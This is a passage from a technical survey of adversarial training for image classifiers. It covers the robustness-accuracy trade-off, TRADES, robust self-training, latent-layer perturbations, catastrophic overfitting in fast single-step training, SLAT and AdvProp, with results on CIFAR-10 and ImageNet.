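Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The classifier with standard training gave weight even to pixels that correlated very weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, without using adversarial examples. Adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. This is good evidence that digits contain non-robust features, at least for linear classifiers, but we can infer little from it about deep networks and photographs.

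On CIFAR-10, a small residual network had 92.20% clean accuracy after standard training. Adversarial training with perturbations of up to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 reduced this to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%. This may be because adversarial training uses no unmodified images, so Tsipras and colleagues also trained on batches that were half ordinary and half attacked. At 8/255, this raised clean accuracy to 84.72%, still below the 92.20% from standard training, and lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

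People recognize photographs and do not notice changes of this size, which suggests that an image classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on certain benchmarks, possibly because the networks use non-robust features that people ignore. If so, the last few points of clean accuracy may depend on features that an attacker can reverse.

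### TRADES and its weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training method, TRADES, that lets the user choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It starts from a way of splitting the robust error, which is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under at least one allowed change. The classifier either gets such an image wrong without any change, or gets it right but has a decision boundary (a place where its answer switches) within the attacker's reach. No image belongs to both groups, so the shares add up:

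$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is 100% minus clean accuracy, and the boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the gap between clean and robust accuracy. The 2017 contest network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.9% and, under AutoAttack, a boundary error of 43.1%. The same architecture with standard training has a natural error of about 5% and a boundary error of about 95%.

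Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error, and reducing one can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly along a line divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$, labelled alternately positive and negative. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that labels every point positive has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is half the first classifier's.

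Training cannot minimize these errors directly, because they are counts and have no useful gradient, so TRADES minimizes smoother upper bounds on them. With two classes, let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign gives the predicted class. A correctly classified image adds to the boundary error only if some allowed $x'$ gives a score of zero or of the opposite sign, so that $f(x)f(x') \le 0$. The hinge loss, $\phi(a) = \max(0, 1-a)$, is never negative and is at least 1 whenever $a \le 0$. The average of $\max_{x'} \phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error for any positive $\lambda$. Similarly, the average of $\phi(f(x)y)$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the true label, is an upper bound on the natural error.

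Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and an image has a score of 2. If an attack can lower the score to −0.5, the product of the two scores is −1 and the penalty is 2. If the attack can only lower it to 0.3, the classifier's answer does not change, but the product is 0.6 and the penalty is still 0.4. Training therefore keeps pushing the boundary away from images that the classifier already gets right.

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace the hinge loss with cross-entropy, which gives the objective they use in practice:

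$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L(f(X), Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{X'} L(f(X), f(X')) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image $X$. The second term, weighted by $1/\lambda$, measures how much the network's output changes between $X$ and the worst allowed version $X'$. Ordinary adversarial training compares the output on $X'$ with the correct label, whereas TRADES compares it with the output on $X$, even if that output is wrong. Researchers can therefore compute the second term on unlabelled images too.

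The training loop resembles that of Mądry and colleagues, with ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10, but it uses the attack to increase the second term. That term's gradient is zero at $X' = X$, where the two outputs agree, so each attack starts from the image plus a tiny amount of random noise.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different weights. They measured robust accuracy against 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

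| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0, and most of that gain came before the weight reached 3. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

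On a wide residual network, TRADES with a weight of 1 gave 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, and a weight of 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. The larger weight gives higher overall accuracy only if more than about a third of the images are attacked. Zhang and colleagues list 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' network, both lower than TRADES achieved with a weight of 1. But Rice and colleagues later showed that plain adversarial training can match the robust accuracy of TRADES if it stops early.

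The table reports results for one method with one network and one dataset, so a different method, or the same method with more data, might not have the same trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

### Simple and unrestricted classifiers

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can arise when the classifier has to be simple, even if a more complex classifier could be both accurate and robust. In one example, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5. With enough features, their sum almost always has the correct sign, because each feature adds 0.02 in the correct direction on average. But the attacker can shift each feature by 0.5 in the wrong direction, which easily reverses the sign of the sum.

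Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier is reliably robust on this problem. Among linear classifiers that add up some of the features, those that use more features have lower clean error but are more vulnerable to attack. A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off by rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them, which undoes the attack completely.

Rounding works only because the features have two possible values. In a harder example, one feature reveals the label, but the attacker can erase that feature. The other features also determine the label, but only through a function that takes exponentially long to compute. A standard classifier can read the label from the first feature, while a robust one has to compute the function.

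Nakkiran did not train any networks. Mądry and colleagues trained two on CIFAR-10, and the wider one lost less clean accuracy, which offers some support for the idea that a lack of capacity causes the loss. However, the wider network also fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Morris, Murray and Stinson, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (October 2026), remove the limit on the model class and consider every way to divide the input space between two classes. They compare the division with the lowest robust error to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error. In any bounded region, the two differ by a distance of at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or order $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth enough. The most robust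 classifier therefore approaches the most accurate one as the budget $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

This is compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. The theorem covers all classifiers, not just linear ones as Morris and colleagues describe it, so a more flexible model class would not remove the trade-off in the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed. The result of Morris and colleagues requires the data to have continuous densities, but one feature in that problem is always +1 or −1 and so does not have one. Their result is also most informative for small attack budgets, but the attack in that problem is large enough to turn one class's weak features into the other's.

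The result has little bearing on trained networks. It limits how far the boundary moves, but not how many more images the classifier gets wrong. For finite data, it requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ samples, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, that is more than $10^{6900}$ samples, ignoring constants, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

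### Data with few underlying dimensions

In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, every weak feature has its own independent noise, so the inputs vary in all $d+1$ dimensions. Photographs vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, because neighbouring pixels are related and most combinations of pixel values look like static. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) cites estimates that MNIST images have about 14 intrinsic dimensions out of 784, and CIFAR-10 images about 35 out of 3,072.

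Javanmard and Mehrabi therefore drop the assumption that every feature has independent noise. In their model, a small number $k$ of hidden variables determines both the label's probability and all $d$ features. If each hidden variable affects many features, an attacker has to make a large total change to the input to imitate a change in that variable. They prove that the Bayes classifier's boundary error then goes to zero as $d$ grows, provided the attack budget is small enough. In a simple case with an $\ell_2$ attack, the budget has to be small compared with $\sqrt{d/k}$, so a fixed budget becomes harmless as $d/k$ increases. The most accurate classifier is then also the most robust, so the trade-off disappears.

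The condition is much stricter for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which can change every feature at once. In the same simple case, $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$ has to go to zero, and a fixed budget such as 8/255 does not meet that requirement, however many pixels the image has.

A classifier can lack robustness even when the data are low-dimensional. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the boundary error of a classifier that uses only one feature stays above some fixed value. They also prove that, for linear classifiers, adversarial training makes the boundary error vanish even when the hidden variables are unknown.

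Their experiments used simulated data and a statistical model fitted to MNIST, for which they could compute the Bayes classifier exactly. That classifier's boundary error shrank as they reduced the number of underlying dimensions. They did not test neural networks. CIFAR-10 images have low intrinsic dimension, yet networks with standard training have a robust accuracy near zero on them, so standard training evidently does not find the robust classifier that such a structure might allow.

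### Separation between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that the classes overlap. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, using datasets that included Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with its classes grouped into broad categories such as "dog" and "bird".

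| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

On CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 levels in at least one colour value. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8 levels cannot turn one image into the other, or make the two identical by changing both. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

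Yang and colleagues prove that if all images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that no attack smaller than $r$ can fool. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest image. An image changed by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its original and more than $r$ from every image of another class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classification is not intrinsic.

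The theorem requires separation between all possible images of each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs must be rare because none appear in the test sets. But a sample from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues would also contain no close pairs, even though no classifier for that problem is both highly accurate and robust. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while the attack can change each feature by only 0.06. Wide gaps between samples are common in high dimensions and do not show that a robust classifier exists. The theorem also does not provide a way to build a robust classifier from a training set, because the classifier needs the distance to every possible image of a class.

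Yang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured 93.81% clean accuracy with standard training and 83.51% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of the unmodified training images correctly, so its clean accuracy was lower because it generalized less well to new images. Under attack, its accuracy was 49.9 points higher on training images than on test images.

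If poor generalization is the cause, methods that improve generalization should reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% on clean images and from 54.37% to 62.41% under ten-step PGD. Standard training with dropout reached 96.66% on clean images, still 2.6 points higher. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES only from 85.55% to 86.43%, more than 7 points below standard training. It raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training by 1.7 points but slightly lowered its robust accuracy.

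### Too little training data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of unlimited data and study linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a class. The correct answers contain no noise, and the true function is linear, perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Even so, adding correctly labelled training examples can make the predictions worse.

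In an example with three inputs, the true function is $x^\top \theta^*$ with weights $\theta^* = (1, 0, 1)$, and the only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, with the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit this example. The method returns the smallest set, $(0, 0, 1)$, which is wrong by 1 on the first weight and right on the second.

If we add the example $(1, 1, 0)$, whose correct answer is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The first weight has improved, but the second is now wrong by 0.5. If the second input is typically much larger than the first, this new error matters more than the improvement. For example, if the two inputs are uncorrelated and their average squared values are 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$.

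Adversarial training also adds correctly labeled examples, and fitting them may make a network fit other images worse. In the regression model, the harm disappears once the examples cover every direction, because then only the true weights fit them all. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as they used more of the training set.

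Tsipras and colleagues had reported what looks like the opposite pattern. With very few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it only when they added more. Both patterns can occur on the same problem. Min and colleagues proved that for a weak attacker, the loss in clean accuracy can first grow with the amount of data and then shrink to zero. For an attacker strong enough to change the true answer, the loss persists even with unlimited data.

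Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy called robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed in 2019. It trains a standard classifier, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled images, and then runs adversarial training on all the images. They prove that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never increases the error on clean inputs, and that the robust error is no larger than the clean error.

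On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 extra images and a wide residual network, with a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
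| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised clean and robust accuracy for both methods, which is direct evidence that a shortage of data causes part of the accuracy loss in trained networks. With smaller budgets, robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than standard training on the labelled images alone.

The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the type of attack. Raghunathan and colleagues trained another network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Its clean accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for standard training, and its accuracy under the worst rotation and shift was 73.9%, compared with 0.2%. Training against these changes did not lower clean accuracy, perhaps because a rotated photograph is also a useful extra example of its class.

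For $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, robust self-training reached 91.8% accuracy on clean images, still 4.6 points less than standard self-training with the same 500,000 images. More data might close the remaining gap, but it is also what one would expect if some of the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on non-robust features.

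## Latent perturbations that add little training cost (2017 and 2021)

Adversarial training is slow and usually lowers clean accuracy. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, avoided both problems by perturbing hidden activations with gradients that standard training already computes. They mainly aimed to raise clean accuracy, and did, but they tested robustness only with FGSM. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, perturbed hidden activations to keep networks from suddenly losing robustness during a fast form of adversarial training. Their network withstood PGD and AutoAttack fairly well, but its clean accuracy was about the same as with ordinary adversarial training.

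### Reusing the previous batch's gradients

To update the weights, standard training runs a batch of images forward through the network and then works backwards from the loss, one layer at a time. On the way back it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's activations, uses it to work out the weight update, and discards it. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's method stores the sign of this gradient and adds it to the next batch's activations:

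$$\tilde h_c^{\,t+1} = h_c^{\,t+1} + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_c} L^{t}\big)$$

Here $h_c^{t+1}$ is what layer $c$ computes for the new batch, and $L^t$ is the loss on the previous batch. Training runs as follows.

1. Run the first batch forward without any perturbation.
2. Run it backward, update the weights, and store the sign of the gradient at each chosen layer.
3. Run the next batch forward, adding $\varepsilon$ times the stored signs at those layers.
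4. Return to step 2 with this batch.

Each image in the new batch receives the signs from the image at the same position in the old batch. The method rescales $\varepsilon$ for each layer according to the range of that layer's gradients. At test time the network runs without perturbations.

FGSM training needs an extra backward pass to compute each image's gradient before perturbing the image. With this method, the perturbation is ready before the new batch arrives, so each update takes one forward and one backward pass, as in standard training.

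### Why another image's gradient can mislead the network

A perturbation computed for one image can also disturb another, and the logits give a simple example. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. Suppose the network gives a cat image probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck. The derivatives are −0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, so a step along the gradient lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit more than the truck logit. Adding the same step to the logits of a truck image therefore raises the logit of a wrong class, dog, more than that of the correct class.

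Deep hidden layers hold similar information about classes across images, so a gradient computed there for one image can also apply to others. A pixel gradient depends much more on where things are in that image.

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa wanted the two images to belong to different classes, so that the perturbation would push the new image towards a wrong class. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of randomly shuffled pairs meet this condition. The example suggests that the condition is not essential, since adding the same step to another cat image would directly lower its cat logit.

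The experiment used a small CIFAR-10 network with standard training and a clean accuracy of 92.4%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM on the pixels lowered accuracy to 41.58%, while adding the previous image's gradients at all layers lowered it to 21.72%. Adding the previous image's gradient only to the pixels had almost no effect. The comparison with FGSM is not quite fair, because the same $\varepsilon$ is not equivalent for pixels and hidden activations, and the latent perturbation acts at several layers at once. But the experiment is good evidence that hidden gradients transfer between images, while pixel gradients mostly do not.

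### Higher clean accuracy, tested only against FGSM

Training with these perturbations raised clean accuracy on every network Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa tried. VGG and AlexNet are older convolutional architectures. The CIFAR figures are averages of five runs.

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 92.1% | 92.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 90.27% | 91.1% |
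| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 91.53% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.1% | 59.2% |

The CIFAR runs in the table used random flips of the training images but no random crops, and the standard ResNets overfitted when trained too long, so any method that reduces overfitting had a lot of room to improve accuracy. A stronger test used a wide residual network, WRN-28-10, with both flips and crops. Its published accuracy with standard training was 96.00% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100. A variant of the latent method that also trains on the unperturbed activations reached 96.38% and 82.9%. The gain was only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 but more than 2 points on CIFAR-100, where it was larger than the gain from dropout.

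Most of the benefit came from perturbing the deeper layers. In one series of VGG runs, standard training gave 89.4% accuracy, perturbing only the earliest layers gave 89.5%, and extending the perturbations to the deepest layers tested gave 91.3%.

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa also compared their method with FGSM training on pixels, which weighted ordinary and attacked images equally. They tested all the networks with FGSM at several attack sizes.

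| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.4% | 67.5% | 49.6% | 41.2% | 34.7% |
| FGSM on pixels | 88.7% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| Previous batch's gradients on hidden layers | 91.2% | 87.95% | 83.84% | 79.11% | 68.37% |

The latent method was better on clean images and against the smallest attack. Pixel training was slightly better at an attack size of 0.04 and almost 9 points better at 0.1. Another network, trained with hidden-layer gradients from the same images instead of the previous ones, had 90.9% clean accuracy. The improvement on clean images therefore seems to come from perturbing hidden layers, and using old gradients mainly reduces the computation needed for training.

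These figures provide little evidence about robustness to strong attacks, because the comparison used only FGSM. The FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues resisted FGSM but failed completely against PGD. The comparison also favored pixel training, which used the same attack in training as in the test.

An experiment on a small two-layer network suggests why the two methods differ on clean images. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa measured how strongly the network's hidden activations responded to small input changes in different directions. FGSM training weakened the response in all directions, including the strongest ones. Latent perturbations weakened it mainly in directions where it was already weak, so the network kept more of the variation that helps classify clean images.

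### Single-step adversarial training

Single-step adversarial training, also called fast adversarial training, replaces the several PGD steps with one FGSM step. Each update then takes two forward and backward passes, compared with eight for seven-step PGD. The method risks catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues observed when they started each step from the unmodified image.

They got much better results by starting from a random point $\eta$ within the budget:

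$$\delta = \operatorname{clip}\big(\eta + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\eta, y))\big)$$

The clip function does the same job as the projection in PGD. With a budget of 8/255 and a step $\alpha$ of 10/255, the network reached 83.81% clean accuracy and 46.06% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Training took 12 minutes on one graphics card. Wong and colleagues also applied their other time-saving measures, such as lower-precision arithmetic, to seven-step PGD training, which took 69 minutes and gave 82.46% clean and 50.69% robust accuracy. The single-step method was therefore nearly six times as fast, but its robust accuracy was 4.6 points lower.

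With a step of 8/255, starting from the previous batch's pixel perturbation gave 42.37% robust accuracy, almost as high as the 44.01% from a random start. This fits Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's finding that pixel gradients barely transfer between images, which would make the old perturbation act much like random noise.

Even with the random start, robust accuracy was 0.00% with a step of 16/255, although clean accuracy rose to 86.05%.

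### Catastrophic overfitting

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, studied a collapse on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. They linked it to a loss of local linearity. FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst allowed change if the loss has the same gradient everywhere within the budget. To measure how closely this condition held, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity dropped sharply when accuracy collapsed.

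Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the benefit of random starts to making the perturbations smaller on average. This is a simpler explanation than the one Wong and colleagues had suggested, that random starts make the training attacks more varied. With a step of 10/255 and a random start, the typical perturbation is about 7/255 per pixel value. A plain FGSM step of 7/255, without a random start, gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts (both with early stopping). Smaller perturbations stay closer to the image, where the linear approximation is more accurate.

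This only postpones the problem. In their experiments, training with random starts worked up to a budget of 9/255 but ended with 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

A collapsed network can resist a large FGSM step and fail against a smaller one. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested such a network, trained at 8/255, and found that its accuracy was high against FGSM steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to classify images correctly at roughly the distance that the training attack reached, but not at shorter distances. PGD takes smaller steps and can find the errors at those distances. As a remedy, they vary the step size at random during training.

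Clean accuracy often improves during catastrophic overfitting, so it does not reveal the problem. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* saved a network's weights every 100 batches and found that, between two checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Once the FGSM images no longer mislead the network, training on them is much like training on ordinary images, so adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less than usual. The training loss is also a poor indicator. Moving the weights from their running average to their collapsed values changed the loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70–77% of the robust accuracy.

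### Park and Lee's single-step latent training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed adding a penalty to the loss to keep gradients at nearby inputs aligned. This worked, but it required extra gradient computations, and in Park and Lee's tests it took about three times as long as FGSM training. Park and Lee tried to get the same effect by perturbing hidden activations, with almost no extra computation. Their method, SLAT (single-step latent adversarial training), processes each batch as follows.

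1. Run the batch forward and backward to get the gradient of the loss at the input and at two hidden layers.
2. Multiply the sign of each gradient by 8/255 to get a perturbation for that layer.
3. Run the same batch forward again, adding each perturbation at its own layer.
4. Compute the loss and update the weights.

SLAT uses gradients from the current images, so it needs the second forward and backward pass that Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa avoided. But FGSM training needs that pass anyway, and the backward pass to the pixels already produces the gradients at the hidden layers. SLAT also trains the network from scratch, while the method in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) fine-tunes networks that were already trained with PGD.

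Park and Lee's argument for why this should help begins with a linear approximation of the perturbed loss. If $K$ is the set of perturbed layers and $\eta_k$ is the step size at layer $k$, then for small steps

$$L_{\text{perturbed}} \approx L + \sum_{k \in K} \eta_k \,\|\nabla_{h_k} L\|_1$$

For example, if a layer has the gradient (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and the step is 0.1, the perturbation raises the loss by 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.08. Minimizing the perturbed loss therefore also shrinks the gradients at these layers. Park and Lee argue that smaller gradients are associated with lower curvature, which keeps the loss close to linear and FGSM accurate.

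The link from small gradients to low curvature is weak. It depends on approximating the curvature by a product of gradients, which can be badly wrong. For example, $x^2$ has a gradient of zero at $x = 0$ but is still curved there. Also, if $K$ contains only the input layer, the formula describes ordinary FGSM training, which collapses, so the argument doesn't explain why adding hidden layers prevents the collapse.

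Park and Lee's measurements are more convincing. The loss around an image was almost linear in the direction of the attack for the SLAT network, but strongly curved for networks trained with FGSM, with or without random starts. The SLAT network also had smaller gradients at the perturbed layers.

The comparison used CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 network and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Training took 30 passes through the data for the methods below. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts.

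| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.86% | 51.63% | 48.65% | 383 |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.88% | 48.90% | 46.22% | 298 |
| FGSM | 87.42% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 101 |
| FGSM with random start | 90.76% | 3.90% | 0.44% | 100 |
| SLAT | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% | 105 |

SLAT took 27% as long as PGD training. Its clean accuracy was about 1 point higher, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 4 points lower. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was almost the same (59.56% for SLAT and 59.59% for PGD training), but SLAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 3 points lower, at 23.02%.

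The table understates how well random starts can work. Park and Lee could reproduce Wong and colleagues' robust accuracy with the original settings, but the network collapsed when they trained for 30 passes. Wong and colleagues' successful run reached 46.06% under PGD with a smaller network, 1 point below SLAT. SLAT is only slightly more robust than a single-step run that succeeds, so its main advantage is that it is less likely to collapse.

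SLAT's results depend heavily on which layers it perturbs. It perturbs the input and the ends of the first two of the network's four main stages. When Park and Lee perturbed the last two stages instead, accuracy under PGD was 0.00%. Perturbing all four stages prevented this collapse but lowered clean accuracy to 81.41% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 43.58%. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa had found the deeper layers most useful, but they were trying to improve clean accuracy.

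Single-step methods have improved since 2021. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes a method that resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on held-out images falls by more than 8 points. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for PGD training that also averages the weights, and took about half as long as PGD training. The paper compares it with about 20 other fast methods, but not with SLAT. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* that fast adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy, and by more as the perturbation budget grows.

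### AdvProp

Perturbing pixels can also raise clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues did this on ImageNet with AdvProp, a method that trains on both the unmodified and the PGD-attacked version of each image. Batch normalization relies on the mean and variance of the activations in each batch, which differ between attacked and unmodified images. Xie and colleagues suspected that this was why earlier attempts to mix the two had lowered clean accuracy.

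AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of normalization layers, one for ordinary images and one for attacked images, and uses the same remaining layers for both. At test time the network uses only the set for ordinary images. These are the clean accuracies for three residual networks.

| Training on ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
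| Mixed images, shared normalization | 73.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| AdvProp | 77.1% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

Separate normalization turned a loss of 1.4 to 3.2 points into a gain of 0.4 to 0.8. It mattered less for EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network. There, standard training reached 84.5% accuracy, mixed training with shared normalization 85.1%, and AdvProp 85.2%. Xie and colleagues attribute the good result with shared normalization to the stronger network and a weaker attack, which had a budget of 4/255 instead of the 16/255 used in earlier studies.

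The best attack strength depended on the size of the network. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest in the series, reached 77.3% accuracy with standard training, 77.6% with AdvProp at a budget of 1/255 and 77.1% at 4/255. EfficientNet-B7 did slightly better with the larger budget. Training on attacked images alone lowered the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B3 from 81.7% to 78.2%.

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on ordinary, corrupted and unusually difficult images, but not on adversarial examples. An update with five PGD steps takes about seven times as much computation as one in standard training, because the five steps come on top of learning from both the original and the adversarial version of each image. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes a version that needs less computation.

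On CIFAR-10 with the WRN-28-10 architecture, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa reached 96.4% clean accuracy, and Park and Lee reached 85.9%. Both perturbed hidden layers, but their training schedules differed. Accuracy was most likely lower for Park and Lee because they also trained against pixel attacks at the full budget of 8/255, which pushes a network to stop using features that such attacks can reverse. AdvProp also trains on attacked images, but it uses smaller budgets and keeps ordinary images in the training set, so the network can still learn from those features. Adversarial perturbations can therefore raise clean accuracy by reducing overfitting, as long as the network does not also have to withstand strong attacks.

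## Latent adversarial fine-tuning of already robust models (2019)

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, perturbed hidden activations to improve networks already trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10, a network given two extra passes through the training data with their method reached 53.04% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 46.19% after two extra passes of ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy was also half a percentage point higher with the latent method. Most of the robustness gain later held up under AutoAttack.

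The paper appears under different first authors because its first three authors contributed equally. The May 2019 preprint lists Sinha first, the July 2019 conference version lists Kumari first, and Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) cite it as Singh et al. in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*.

### Attacking a robust network at its hidden layers

A network can be split at any hidden layer $i$. The first part, $h_i$, turns the image into that layer's activations, and the second part, $g_i$, turns the activations into logits, so the whole network is $f(x) = g_i(h_i(x))$. Kumari and colleagues tested the second part on its own by running PGD on the activations instead of the pixels.

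Such an attack needs a budget, and 8/255 means nothing for activations, whose scale differs from layer to layer. They therefore measured how far an ordinary pixel attack moves the activations at that layer:

$$\varepsilon_i \propto \operatorname{mean}_{x}\, \|h_i(x) - h_i(x_{\text{adv}})\|_\infty$$

This is the largest change that the pixel attack causes in any single activation for each test image, averaged over images. The preprint has an equals sign here, but the conference version gives only a proportionality, without the constant.

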